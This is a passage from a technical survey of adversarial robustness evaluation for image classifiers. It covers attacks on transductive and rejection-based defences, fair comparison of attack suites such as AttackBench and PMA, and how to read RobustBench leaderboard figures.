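| Fixed Point Attack | 96.81% |
| GMSA-AVG | 79.37% |
| GMSA-MIN | 6.17% |

A tester who ran only GMSA-AVG would have overestimated robust accuracy by at least 73 points. Some of GMSA-MIN's advantage may come from its longer PGD runs.

Chen and colleagues, who designed GMSA, also had the idea of using DANN as a defence against adversarial examples. GMSA's largest advantage over the simpler attacks was on this defence. On the two published defences, RMC and DENT, the simpler attacks were nearly as good or better.

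### Transductive adversarial training

GMSA reduced the accuracy of transductive adversarial training, which retrains the network for every batch, to 54.12%. This is still 8.8 points above the static network's accuracy. Under AutoAttack, the gain would have been 26.8 points. Chen and colleagues call the remaining 8.8-point gain somewhat surprising.

It probably has little to do with learning from the test pictures. According to Chen and colleagues, training the new network requires only the labelled training set, and the batch only determines when the training happens. In *Two Heads are Actually Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2024) retrained networks with and without an extra objective that uses the test pictures, and accuracy under GMSA was 51.6% in both cases.

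The gain likely comes from the attacker never seeing the final network. Each new network is probably about as easy to attack directly as the static one, since the same training method produced it. A defender who reused a network for several batches could therefore lose the benefit if the attacker obtained or queried it in the meantime.

The reported gain is much larger with a limit of 128/255 on the overall distance. Palumbo and colleagues give 44.5% for a static network under AutoAttack and 81.3% for transductive adversarial training under GMSA. A 37-point gain from retraining the same kind of network is large enough to suggest that GMSA's images transferred poorly in this test, and that a better transfer attack could lower the 81.3% considerably.

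### URejectron

URejectron, from *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020), can refuse to label a picture. The paper places no limit on how far the attacker may change the test pictures. URejectron trains a discriminator to tell the training pictures from the test batch, and rejects those it confidently recognises as test pictures. Clean test pictures should be hard to distinguish from training pictures, while attacked ones should be easier.

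The theory behind it limits both the errors on accepted pictures and the number of clean pictures rejected. For a related algorithm, Rejectron, the classifier accepts a picture only if T further classifiers give it the same label. If they accept all n training pictures, then with probability at least 1 − δ the share of n new clean pictures that they reject is at most

(1/n) · ( d(T + 1) · log(2n) + log(1/δ) )

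where d is the *VC dimension*, a measure of how many different labellings the classifiers can fit. For n = 30,000, T = 1 and d = 2,000, the bound is already above 1, and a share can never exceed 1 anyway. Modern image networks usually have a much larger VC dimension, so the guarantee says little about them.

Chen and colleagues tried URejectron on pictures of German traffic signs in ten classes. Half of each test batch consisted of normal pictures and half of attacked ones. The defence worked as intended against pictures from a PGD attack, but it failed in two other cases:

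- The Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for very small changes, produced pictures that the discriminator accepted and the classifier mislabelled.
- When the normal pictures were slightly brighter than the training pictures, URejectron rejected all of them, although the classifier alone labelled 98.9% of them correctly.

The discriminator learns to detect any difference between the two sets, whether or not it affects the label. These two failures did not require GMSA. Palumbo and colleagues later combined GMSA with a loss designed to fool the discriminator as well. At URejectron's best setting, this attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 14.5%, and the defence no longer rejected anything.

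### TLDR and the rejection-aware loss

Palumbo and colleagues then built their own defence with a reject option, called TLDR (Transductive Learning Defense with Rejection). It works in two steps:

1. Train a network adversarially on the labelled training set. In the second half of training, also teach it to give the same label to every small variation of each test picture.
2. For each test picture, use PGD to look for a differently labelled picture within a small distance, the *rejection radius*. If there is one, reject the test picture. Otherwise return its label.

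In the CIFAR-10 tests, the radius was two colour steps, a quarter of the attacker's budget. If the attacker has altered a picture, TLDR is counted as correct if it either rejects the picture or gives the right label. If the picture is unaltered, TLDR must give the right label. The attacker can therefore also win by leaving a picture unaltered when TLDR would reject it.

These results are for a small network, ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10. The attacker ran PGD and AutoAttack on a stand-in network and transferred the resulting images to the target network.

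| Attack on TLDR | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy loss | 79.4% |
| PGD, rejection-aware loss | 78.1% |
| AutoAttack | 75.6% |
| GMSA, cross-entropy loss | 85.3% |
| GMSA, rejection-aware loss | 73.9% |

With the ordinary loss, GMSA was the weakest attack of the five, nearly ten points behind AutoAttack. Fooling many rehearsed models is no use if the pictures end up close to a decision boundary, because TLDR then rejects them. The rejection-aware loss adds a term for this:

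L_REJ(z) = cross-entropy(z, y) + λ′ · ‖z − p(z)‖

Here z is the attacked picture, y is its true label and λ′ sets the weight of the second term. The point p(z) is the picture within the rejection radius of z at which the network's scores for its top two labels are closest. If a decision boundary passes within the radius, p(z) lies on it. Otherwise, p(z) usually lies at the edge of the permitted region, as far from z as possible. If the radius is 2 colour steps, a mislabelled picture 1 step past the boundary is 1 step from p(z), and TLDR rejects it. A mislabelled picture 3 steps past the boundary is 2 steps from p(z), the maximum, and TLDR accepts the wrong label.

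Before the attack has crossed the boundary, the second term would push the picture back towards the middle of the correct class, so Palumbo and colleagues switch the term off until the label is wrong. They also treat p(z) as fixed when computing the gradient, since differentiating through the search for it took much more computation and did not improve the results. Finally, the attack submits the original picture instead of the altered one if the original makes more of the rehearsed models fail.

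The choice of loss also matters without transduction. On a fixed adversarially trained network with a reject option, accuracy was 59.2% under AutoAttack, 52.4% under PGD with cross-entropy and 45.8% under PGD with the rejection-aware loss. AutoAttack tends to stop just past the boundary, where this defence rejects pictures. Elsewhere, the paper reports 63.4% rather than 45.8% for an adversarially trained network with rejection under the same rejection-aware attack. It does not explain the difference, so comparisons with the rejection-only defence are uncertain.

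### Tramèr's check on detector claims

Claims about defences that may reject pictures are hard to judge, because there are few reliable results to compare them with. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, links them to ordinary robust accuracy. A detector that is robust at a budget of ε can be turned into a classifier that is robust at ε/2 and has no reject option:

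1. Give the picture to the detector. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the picture, search everything within ε/2 for a picture that it accepts, and use the label of that one.

Suppose ε is 8 and the attacker, who has half that budget, raises a colour value from 100 to 104. The search covers 100 to 108. This range includes the clean picture, which a robust detector accepts, so the search always finds a picture the detector accepts. Everything in the range is within 8 of the original, where the detector either rejects a picture or labels it correctly, so any picture the search finds has the right label.

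Nobody can carry out this search for a real network, because there are far too many pictures to check. But Tramèr notes that researchers know of no way to gain robustness just by using more computation, while there is growing evidence that the amount of training data limits it. A detector's claimed accuracy at 8/255 is therefore suspicious if it is well above the best classifier's accuracy at 4/255, which in 2021 was about 79% on CIFAR-10 without extra data. For 12 of 14 published detectors, the claims implied a classifier far better than any known, and later attacks completely broke many of these detectors.

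Palumbo and colleagues applied this check in the 2023 version of their paper. TLDR's 73.9% was below 79%, which they took as evidence that their evaluation was reliable. The 2024 version keeps the 73.9% for ResNet-20 but adds a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, whose 81.6% on CIFAR-10 and 57.9% on CIFAR-100 are now the main results. The new CIFAR-10 figure is above 79%, and the 2024 version no longer mentions the check.

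This does not refute the 81.6%. Tramèr's proof requires a fixed detector that handles every picture within the budget, whereas the network TLDR trains for a batch has to handle only the pictures in that batch. The best accuracy at 4/255 has also probably risen above 79%, because the best static accuracy at 8/255 that Palumbo and colleagues cite rose from 66.6% in the first version of their paper to 71.1% in the second. For the same reasons, passing the check in 2023 was only weak evidence for TLDR.

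Comparing TLDR with the static networks from the same paper is more informative. An adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 kept 60.2% accuracy at 4/255, and the same type of network with a reject option kept 60.1% at 8/255, almost exactly as Tramèr's result would suggest. TLDR scored 21 points higher with the same architecture.

The ResNet-20 experiments suggest where such gains come from. Here Palumbo and colleagues removed one component of TLDR at a time and attacked the result with GMSA:

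| Reject option | Test pictures used in training | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 73.9% |
| yes | no | 72.5% |
| no | yes | 51.6% |
| no | no | 51.6% |

Learning from the test pictures added at most 1.4 points. Most of the gain came from rejection, and some probably came from training a new network that the attacker had not seen. If the same is true of the larger network, the 81.6% depends heavily on how well GMSA's pictures transfer to that unseen network.

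Palumbo and colleagues also ran a *binarization test*, which modifies a network so that an adversarial example certainly exists and then checks whether the attack finds it. The usual pass mark is 95%. PGD with the rejection-aware loss found 97.3% to 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 93.5% to 95.3% on MNIST, so it narrowly failed some of the MNIST tests. The loss seems to work reasonably well, but these tests used fixed networks and did not measure transfer to a new one.

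Nobody appears to have published an independent attack on TLDR or on transductive adversarial training. One likely reason is the training time. TLDR takes up to twice as long to train as an ordinary adversarially trained network, and GMSA has to retrain it in every iteration. Transductive adversarial training should take less computation to re-test, because its networks do not depend on the attacked batch. A tester could train 30 or 40 of them once, attack 10, then 20, then 30 together, and measure the accuracy of the remaining networks each time. If that accuracy kept falling as the attacked group grew, the 54.12% figure would be too high.

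## How to compare two attack suites fairly

The comparison of AutoAttack and GMSA on RMC was unequal because only GMSA could rerun the defence. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) describe three other faults that recur when researchers present a new attack. The researchers test it on different models or with a different measure from earlier work, rely on rewritten versions of older attacks that nobody has checked against the original code, and let some attacks use far more computation than others.

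### What has to be the same

Both suites should attack the same trained models on the same pictures, with the same perturbation budget. The choice of pictures can matter more than the choice of attack. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) attacked five ImageNet models on the usual test pictures and on a million pictures from the web. They counted a picture as robust if the model kept its original answer, right or wrong. By that measure, robustness was above 59% on the usual pictures and below 19% on the web pictures, and the models ranked in a different order.

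Computation is harder to equalise. A PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, while a Square Attack query needs only a forward pass. Some versions of FAB make two backward passes per step where one would do. Comparing numbers of steps therefore favours attacks whose steps take more computation, so it is better to count forward and backward passes.

Restarts also use passes. Xie and colleagues gave one attack a total of 100 steps against a CIFAR-10 model. Using them all in a single run left the model with 67.72% accuracy, while splitting them into two runs left 67.80% and five runs left 68.18%. An evaluator who adds restarts without counting them may credit the attack with an improvement that came only from the extra computation.

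Both suites also need the same access to the defence. If one may use BPDA or average over the defender's random numbers, the other should be allowed to as well, as in Yao and colleagues' comparison of Adaptive AutoAttack with AutoAttack. Finally, the tester should check what each program returns. Many return the last picture they tried instead of the best one, and AutoAttack by default returns the original picture when it fails.

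### Why averages are not enough

Suppose a model classifies 100 pictures correctly. Attack A breaks 45 of them and attack B breaks 43, including 38 that A also breaks. Robust accuracy is 55% under A and 57% under B. Together the attacks break 45 + 43 − 38 = 50 pictures, so robust accuracy under the two combined is 50%.

Working out the combined figure requires a list of which pictures each attack broke, because the two averages alone do not determine it. If B had broken only pictures that A also broke, the combined figure would have been 55%, and with as little overlap as possible it would have been 12%.

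The list also shows that the averages are weak evidence that A is stronger. A alone breaks 7 pictures and B alone breaks 5, so the 2-point difference has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The combined figure has no such uncertainty as an upper bound for these 100 pictures, because each of the 50 broken pictures is a proven failure of the defence.

Suppose the tester has already run A and can run only one more attack. Attack C breaks only 20 pictures, but A missed 10 of them.

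| Second attack | Accuracy alone | Pictures A missed | Accuracy together with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 57% | 5 | 50% |
| C | 80% | 10 | 45% |

C is the better addition, although B is much the stronger attack on its own.

This happens with real attacks. Xie and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 defence by Bai and colleagues, called "Mixing" in their tables, with their own attack, PMA, and then added one other attack at a time:

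| Attack | Accuracy alone | Accuracy together with PMA |
|---|---|---|
| PMA | 68.43% | – |
| Margin Decomposition | 68.59% | 68.26% |
| PGD with the DLR loss | 69.55% | 68.04% |

PGD alone is almost a point weaker than Margin Decomposition, but it adds more than twice as much when combined with PMA. This is probably because PMA copies Margin Decomposition's two-stage search, so PMA and Margin Decomposition tend to fail on the same images.

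An attack's contribution also depends on the order in which the attacks run. Margin Decomposition lowered accuracy by 0.17 points when it ran directly after PMA, but by only 0.06 points when three other attacks ran in between. A small contribution from the last attack in a suite is therefore weak evidence that the attack is poor.

Running two attacks takes more computation than running one, so a pair should also have to beat a single attack that runs for longer. If A and B together break 50 pictures, and A alone breaks 50 with twice as many steps, the tester gains nothing by adding B.

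### Robust accuracy or the smallest perturbation

The usual score for a *fixed-budget* attack such as PGD is the model's accuracy under attack at a given ε. For a *minimum-norm* attack such as FAB, it is often the median size of the smallest successful changes to the input.

A minimum-norm attack gives more information than a fixed-budget attack. Suppose it breaks four pictures with changes of 3, 6, 9 and 14 colour steps. Accuracy is then 75% at a budget of 4, 50% at 8 and 25% at 12. The four sizes give the accuracy at every budget, whereas a single PGD run at 8 gives it only at 8.

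A fixed-budget attack can produce the curve too, if the tester runs it repeatedly. The tester starts with a budget of 1 and doubles it until the attack succeeds, say at 8, then narrows down the threshold by trying 6, and then 5 or 7 depending on the result. Each try is a separate attack, so if the total number of passes is fixed, each attack gets fewer of them.

The two measures can rank attacks differently. An attack may find the nearest adversarial example for easy images and fail on hard ones, which gives it a good median but a poor score at 8/255.

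### How AttackBench scores an attack

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for comparing attacks under equal conditions. It covers 20 gradient-based attacks in 102 implementations from six public libraries and the original authors' code. The targets are five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. One model for each dataset has no defence, and the CIFAR-10 set includes the Xiao model, which has masked gradients.

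AttackBench allows every attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per picture. It counts them with a wrapper around the model, so nobody has to edit the attack's code. Once an attack has used its allowance, the wrapper returns a correct classification and a gradient of zero, which ends the search without crashing the program. The wrapper also keeps the best adversarial example the attack found, even if the attack would have discarded it.

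Fixed-budget attacks go through the doubling and halving procedure, with ten tries per picture. That leaves about 200 passes, or 100 ordinary PGD steps, for each try.

AttackBench then takes the smallest successful change that any attack found for each picture. These give the lowest known curve of accuracy against budget. Let a be the clean accuracy and ε₀ the budget at which this best curve reaches zero. The score, called *optimality*, is

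(a · ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (a · ε₀ − area under the best curve)

with both areas measured from 0 to ε₀. An attack that always matches the best known result scores 1, and one that breaks nothing within ε₀ scores 0.

Suppose the smallest known changes for four correctly classified pictures are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and one attack needs 2, 6, 6 and 8. Here ε₀ is 8, and the area under each curve equals the average change, which is 5 for the best curve and 5.5 for the attack. The optimality is (8 − 5.5)/(8 − 5), or 0.83. The attack loses 17% because it needed a change of 6 instead of 4 on one picture. Robust accuracy at a budget of 8 would have been the same for the attack as for the best curve.

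### What AttackBench found

When the limit applied to the largest change to any value, the two strongest attacks on CIFAR-10 were APGD-T, with an average optimality of 97.6%, and untargeted APGD, with 97.5%. FGSM scored 62.9%. Both APGD attacks are parts of AutoAttack, and both did well although they were built for a fixed budget. Other attacks led under other limits, such as PDPGD on CIFAR-10 when the limit applied to the sum of the changes. No attack reached 100% under any limit, so combinations of attacks should do better than any single attack.

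None of the top attacks used a fixed step size, and nearly all rescaled the gradient so that its size did not determine the length of the step. This supports Croce and Hein's decision to have APGD adjust its step size automatically.

The averages hide large differences between models. These are the scores on two of the CIFAR-10 models, one by Stutz and colleagues and the other the Xiao model:

| Attack | Stutz model | Xiao model |
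|---|---|---|
| APGD, original code | 99.0% | 93.2% |
| APGD-T, original code | 96.2% | 94.7% |
| FAB, original code | 98.1% | 0.8% |
| FGSM | 62.1% | 51.8% |
| APGD, TorchAttacks library | 61.7% | 56.4% |

FAB is close to the best attack on the first model but fails on the second, the Xiao model. It found adversarial examples there for 97.4% of the pictures, but with changes far larger than necessary. A success rate that ignores the size of the change would have hidden this failure.

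The high scores on the Xiao model also need caution. AttackBench contains only attacks that use gradients, so its "best" curve is the best that gradient attacks achieved. In earlier tests, the gradient-free Square Attack lowered this model's accuracy by a further 10 points or more, so an attack can score 95% on this model and still be far from the true worst case.

The TorchAttacks program in the last row of the table made one forward pass and no backward pass, so it presumably only recorded the pictures that the model already mislabelled. By the formula, it should have scored about zero, but it scored 56% and 62%. This suggests that the lower end of the published rankings is unreliable, though the problem does not affect the leading attacks.

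### The same attack in different libraries

Two implementations of the same attack can give very different results. With a limit on the sum of the changes, the original APGD code scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, and the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely used library, scored about 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to the library's default of starting each attack from five random points instead of one, which makes it run out of passes before it has tried the smaller budgets. Running the library's version at a single budget, with no limit on passes, would probably make the difference much smaller.

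On ImageNet, with a limit on the largest change, the original code scored only 39.1%, while the version in another library, AdvLib, scored 97.0%. The original used the cross-entropy loss and AdvLib used DLR. The loss may not fully explain the gap, because the original code had scored 97.5% on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy.

Speed also varies between implementations of the same attack. On one of the CIFAR-10 models, the original APGD-T took 626 seconds and AdvLib's version took 169, though they made similar numbers of passes and reached almost the same optimality (99.5% and 99.4%). AdvLib is the only library of those tested that can give each image in a batch its own budget, which probably explains much of the speed difference. If a new attack runs four times as fast as an old one, the difference may therefore come from the implementations rather than the attacks.

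For a fair comparison, researchers should report the library, the version and every setting that differs from the original code. They can check that the program works by running the older attack on a model with a published result.

### PMA: nearly the same result for less computation

PMA, the Probability Margin Attack, is a single attack that comes close to the full AutoAttack suite on adversarially trained models. It was published at the CVPR conference in 2025. Xie and colleagues changed the loss to

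p_max − p_y

where p_y is the probability the network gives to the true label and p_max is the highest probability it gives to any wrong one.

With the logits 5, 3 and 1 again, and the first label correct, the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, so the new loss is −0.75. The third label gets 12% of the total upward weight in the gradient of cross-entropy, but only 5.5% with the new loss. This smaller share falls to zero as the probabilities of the top two labels become equal. The attack therefore raises several wrong labels at first and concentrates on one as it gets close to success.

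PMA runs for 100 steps. It optimises only one of the two probabilities for the first 25, then switches to the full loss. In each stage, the step size starts large and shrinks along a cosine curve.

Xie and colleagues tested PMA on 29 of the highest-ranked RobustBench models, covering CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They also tested PMA+, which adds APGD-T.

| Attack | Accuracy compared with AutoAttack, 29 models | Running time compared with AutoAttack |
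|---|---|---|
| PMA | from 0.03 points lower to 0.37 points higher | about 3% |
| PMA+ | 0.02 to 0.15 points lower | about 25% |

PMA+ was stronger than AutoAttack on every model, but a difference of 0.15 points is only 15 pictures out of 10,000. The practical gain is the time saved. On one ImageNet model, PMA took 718 seconds and AutoAttack took 22,328.

These results apply to adversarially trained models with useful gradients. PMA's loss uses probabilities, so huge logits make its gradient vanish, as they do with cross-entropy. APGD-T protects PMA+ from that failure. Neither PMA nor PMA+ includes a gradient-free attack, so a tester who suspects masked gradients still needs Square Attack.

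Xie and colleagues also ran PMA together with 16 other attacks on the ten CIFAR-10 models. On nine of them, the 17 attacks together lowered accuracy only 0.07 to 0.18 points further than AutoAttack did, so other gradient attacks found few adversarial examples that AutoAttack had missed. On Bai's Mixing model, they lowered it a further 0.99 points, from 68.06% to 67.07%.

### Suites built for a chosen amount of computation

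AutoAttack always runs the same four attacks, and users cannot make it slightly faster or slightly more thorough. AutoAE earlier tried to build suites automatically by dividing a number of steps among several attacks at one fixed perturbation budget. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) used minimum-norm attacks to extend the idea to the whole curve of robustness across perturbation budgets.

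Their program starts with an empty suite. At each step, it considers giving any attack more passes, in blocks of 100 and up to 1,000 for a single run, and chooses the change that raises the suite's average optimality most per added pass. If 100 passes of one attack would add half a point and 1,000 passes of another would add two points, it chooses the first. This accounts for overlap between attacks, because an attack that finds nothing new doesn't raise the average. The program chooses random restarts and runs aimed at particular wrong labels in the same way.

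Scionis and colleagues built suites with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per picture, using 17 models to choose the attacks and 13 others to test the result. Each test used 1,000 pictures. The table compares the largest suites with AutoAttack on the 13 test models:

| Limit on | Models where the suite did at least as well, whole curve | Same, at the usual budget | Average accuracy under the suite at the usual budget |
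|---|---|---|---|
| sum of the changes | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points lower |
| overall distance | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| largest change | 10 | 5 | 0.2 points higher |

In the last row, which is the setting most researchers use, AutoAttack remained slightly stronger at the usual budget. The new suites looked better in the same row when the score covered the whole curve, so the choice of measure decided which suite ranked higher.

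The comparison over whole curves is also biased towards the new suites. The best known curve comes from the same pool of attacks as the suites, and that pool excludes AutoAttack's FAB and Square Attack. Each AutoAttack run covers only one budget, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at about ten budgets and joined the points with straight lines. Where the true curve falls below these lines, they overstate the accuracy and make AutoAttack look weaker than it is.

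More passes helped the new suites by very different amounts. These are accuracies at the usual budget, in percent, for four of the test models:

| Model and limit | AutoAttack | Passes AutoAttack used | 4,000 passes | 8,000 | 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, CIFAR-10, largest change | 67.8 | 6,691 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| Engstrom, ImageNet, largest change | 32.2 | 3,244 | 33.7 | 33.6 | 33.1 |
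| Rodriguez-Munoz, ImageNet, overall distance | 20.3 | 2,204 | 16.8 | 15.7 | 15.5 |
| Rade, CIFAR-10, sum of changes | 5.3 | 733 | 7.0 | 4.9 | 4.4 |

AutoAttack has a single figure in each row because it has no setting for the number of passes. The number it uses depends on the model, since it drops each picture as soon as one attack succeeds. It used only 192 passes per picture on a test model with no robustness.

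On the Wang model, the smallest new suite matched AutoAttack with 40% fewer passes. On the Rade model, it did worse than AutoAttack despite using more than five times as many passes, and beating AutoAttack took 8,000 passes. A reader who compared only the 12,000-pass results with AutoAttack would see the gain on the Rade model but miss that it took 16 times AutoAttack's computation.

Testers should not rely on these suites when a defence masks gradients, because every attack in them follows gradients. Scionis and colleagues name this as a limitation and suggest adding black-box attacks to the pool.

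### Small gains and large gains

On adversarially trained models, a better suite usually changes AutoAttack's result by a fraction of a percentage point at the standard perturbation limits of 8/255 or 4/255. PMA+ gained at most 0.15 points, and the 17-attack combination gained more than 0.2 points on only one of ten models. On models that mask their gradients, the choice of attack can make a hundred times as much difference. Adaptive AutoAttack succeeded on up to 50.8% more of the images than AutoAttack, and GMSA's largest gains came on defences that retrain their model, where AutoAttack had attacked the wrong network.

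Ordinary models and models with masked gradients need separate results, because an average over both groups is misleading. If a new attack gains 0.1 points on each of 20 ordinary models and 40 points on one model with masked gradients, its average gain is 2 points, which doesn't match its gain on any of the models.

### When a longer attack changes the order of the models

A weak attack does little harm to a comparison of models if it overestimates the robustness of all of them equally. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the overestimates can be very unequal. The "budget" in the title is the number of attack steps, and the permitted change to the input stays the same.

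One study trained a simple classifier on top of each of 42 pretrained image networks, most of them undefended. It then ran PGD with 10 steps and with 200, using five random starts for each of two step sizes. ViT-B/16 kept 60.1% of its correct answers after 10 steps and 8.4% after 200. The same increase in steps lowered the share by only 2.0 points for DINO ViT-S/16, but by at least 20 points for 17 of the 42 networks.

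Accuracy after 10 steps did not predict which networks would collapse. Its rank correlation with the accuracy lost later was −0.006. Running the long attack on every network would identify them, but this took 41 hours on GPUs instead of about 2.

Huang and colleagues found a better warning sign in the data from the short attack. For each picture they record the *margin*, the lead of the true label's logit over its closest rival, and three measures of how far it falls:

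- L, the fall that the gradient at the original picture predicts for one full-size step;
- D₁, the actual fall after that step;
- D₁₀, the fall after the 10-step attack.

The *drift* is (D₁₀ − D₁)/L, where D₁ and D₁₀ are the falls in margin after one step and ten steps, and L is the fall the gradient predicts. It measures how much the attack gained by changing direction along the way. Suppose the margin is 6, the gradient predicts a fall of 4, one step achieves 3 and ten steps achieve 5. The image is still classified correctly, with a margin of 1, and the drift is (5 − 3)/4 = 0.5. A high drift suggests that the first gradient was a poor guide and that a longer search may reduce the margin further.

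The median drift had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the later loss of accuracy, and 0.88 on a separate set of 11 networks. If a tester could run the long attack on only 11 networks from the first set, choosing those with the highest drift would find 11 of the 17 that collapse, while choosing those with the highest accuracy after 10 steps would find 5.

The number of attack steps may matter less for adversarially trained models. Huang and colleagues tested four robust networks, and none lost any accuracy when the attack was extended from 10 to 200 steps. But they allowed an overall distance of only 0.25 on ImageNet pictures, where Scionis and colleagues used 3.0. The networks had such large margins at 0.25 that even a strong attack was unlikely to succeed, so this result does not show that 10 steps would be enough at the usual budgets.

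The ranking of models can also depend on how large a change the attack is allowed to make. When Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten different limits on the overall distance, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places. At the usual limit of 0.5, a model by Wang and colleagues kept 71.1% accuracy and one by Maini and colleagues 58.9%, but at larger limits the Maini model was ahead. To rank models without choosing a limit, Scionis and colleagues compare the areas under the curves of accuracy against limit. By that measure, the Maini model led by about a point.

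They also suggest a way to save computation when comparing a new model with an established one. If the new model's curve after 4,000 passes is already below the old model's curve after 12,000, the tester can reject the new model, since more passes can only lower its curve. This is a sensible way to screen candidates, but it does not prove that the new model is less robust, because the old model's curve is also only an upper bound. An attack designed for the old model might lower its curve below the new model's.

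## How to read a RobustBench ranking

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy. It grew out of the list of AutoAttack results that Croce and Hein kept, and its stated goal is "to systematically track the real progress in adversarial robustness".

Each dataset and threat model has its own table. In the main tables, an attacker can change each colour value by at most 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and by at most 4/255 on ImageNet. Other tables cover common corruptions such as fog, without an attacker. There, "robust accuracy" means average accuracy over many types and strengths of corruption, so the figures can't be compared with the ones discussed here.

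### How a model gets onto the list

Researchers normally propose their own models. They run the project's evaluation program, which measures clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, and submit the results. Croce and colleagues also require a public paper and a copy of the trained network, which may stay private, and then repeat the AutoAttack test. They may temporarily list a model without a copy of the network if its authors have run AutoAttack, but they mark the result as unverified and can remove it later.

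Anyone may submit a lower figure for a listed model if they find a better attack.

### The three exclusions

Three kinds of classifier are not allowed, because standard attacks tend to fail on them whether or not they are robust:

- **Classifiers whose gradients are zero.** Attacks without gradients are usually weaker, and BPDA needs a stand-in chosen for each defence, which is hard to standardise.
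- **Classifiers that use random numbers.** EOT is not always enough, and a picture that gets a different label on each run has no single correct score.
- **Classifiers that run an optimisation loop on each picture.** Computing gradients through the loop is difficult or very expensive, and testers usually need a loss written for that defence.

Croce and colleagues prioritised reliable figures over covering every defence, and they acknowledge that this may bias the leaderboard. It excludes diffusion purifiers, most other test-time defences and randomised smoothing, although smoothing can come with a proof of robustness. Variants of adversarial training fill the top places, but their ranking is not evidence that they beat the excluded kinds of defence. Croce and colleagues said they would relax the rules if someone found a reliable standard test for these defences. The project's documentation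 still included the rules in May 2026.

Some models with misleading gradients still get onto the leaderboard, because the first rule only requires gradients that are "in general" non-zero. Kang's defence, which adds a layer that solves a differential equation, is on the CIFAR-10 list. It scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but adversarial examples transferred from the network it was built on lowered its score to 64.20%, below the original network's 66.56%.

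### What the columns mean

Besides the title, architecture and place of publication, each row has five columns:

| Column | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | accuracy on unaltered pictures |
| AutoAttack robust accuracy | accuracy under the standard suite |
| Best known robust accuracy | the lowest accuracy on record under AutoAttack or any other attack |
| AA eval. potentially unreliable | whether AutoAttack's automatic warning applies |
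| Extra data | whether training used data from outside the dataset |

RobustBench ranks models by the best known figure, the lowest upper bound available for each model on its robust accuracy. Some models have been tested with more attacks than others, so these figures are less comparable across models than those in the AutoAttack column. When two models are close, a reader should check which attacks produced each figure.

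Notes under the titles often give this information. They also show that the figures for seven CIFAR-10 models use a budget of 0.031 (about 7.9/255), which is slightly easier to withstand than 8/255.

### MeanSparse and the CIFAR-100 reversal

The second entry on the CIFAR-100 list shows why the two robust-accuracy columns matter. It uses MeanSparse, a 2024 method by Amini and colleagues that adds an operation to a network after adversarial training. The entry applies this method to the network by Wang and colleagues that now ranks first.

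A *feature* is one of the numbers that a network computes on the way from the picture to the label. MeanSparse works out the average μ of each feature over the training data. If a feature's value a is close to the average, MeanSparse replaces it with the average:

output = μ if |a − μ| ≤ T, and output = a otherwise

where T is a threshold. The idea is that small variations around the average matter little for recognising the picture but can carry an attacker's changes through the network.

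Suppose μ is 2.0 and T is 0.5. Every value from 1.5 to 2.5 becomes 2.0, so the slope in this range is zero. An attacker following the gradient therefore has no reason to raise a feature from 2.3 to 2.6, even though doing so would make the output jump from 2.0 to 2.6. Features outside the range still pass on their gradients, so AutoAttack can make some progress and the model does not break the rule against zero gradients.

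BPDA deals with this by treating the operation as "no change" on the backward pass. The attacker then sees which way to push the feature and can keep pushing until it leaves the flat range. RobustBench lists these results for CIFAR-100, in which APGD with BPDA produced the last figure:

| Network | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' network | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 44.78% | 42.25% |

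Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse seems to raise robust accuracy by 2.11 points. By the best known figures, it lowers it by 0.41 points, which reverses the order of the two networks.

A difference of 0.41 points is only 41 pictures, and the two networks were not tested with exactly the same attacks, so this result alone is weak evidence that MeanSparse reduces robustness. But the documentation by Croce and colleagues lists six MeanSparse models across four tables, and each scores between 0.26 and 2.13 points lower than the matching network without MeanSparse. MeanSparse is therefore unlikely to make these networks more robust.

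*VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, still names a MeanSparse network as the most robust on CIFAR-10, with 75.28%, its accuracy under AutoAttack. The network's best known robust accuracy is 73.10%, which puts it second.

### The standings in spring 2026

These are the top three models in each table. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 figures come from copies of the RobustBench tables stored on 2 and 3 April 2026. The ImageNet figures come from the project's documentation as of 22 May 2026, which gives only one robust accuracy per model.

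| Dataset | Rank | Model | Clean | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | Bartoldson et al., WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | MeanSparse, added to the network above | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | Bartoldson et al., WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | Wang et al., WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
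| CIFAR-100 | 2 | MeanSparse, added to the network above | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3 | MixedNUTS, a combination of two networks | 83.08% | 41.91% | 41.80% |
| ImageNet | 1 | MIMIR, Swin-L | 78.62% | – | 59.68% |
| ImageNet | 2 | Liu et al., Swin-L | 78.92% | – | 59.56% |
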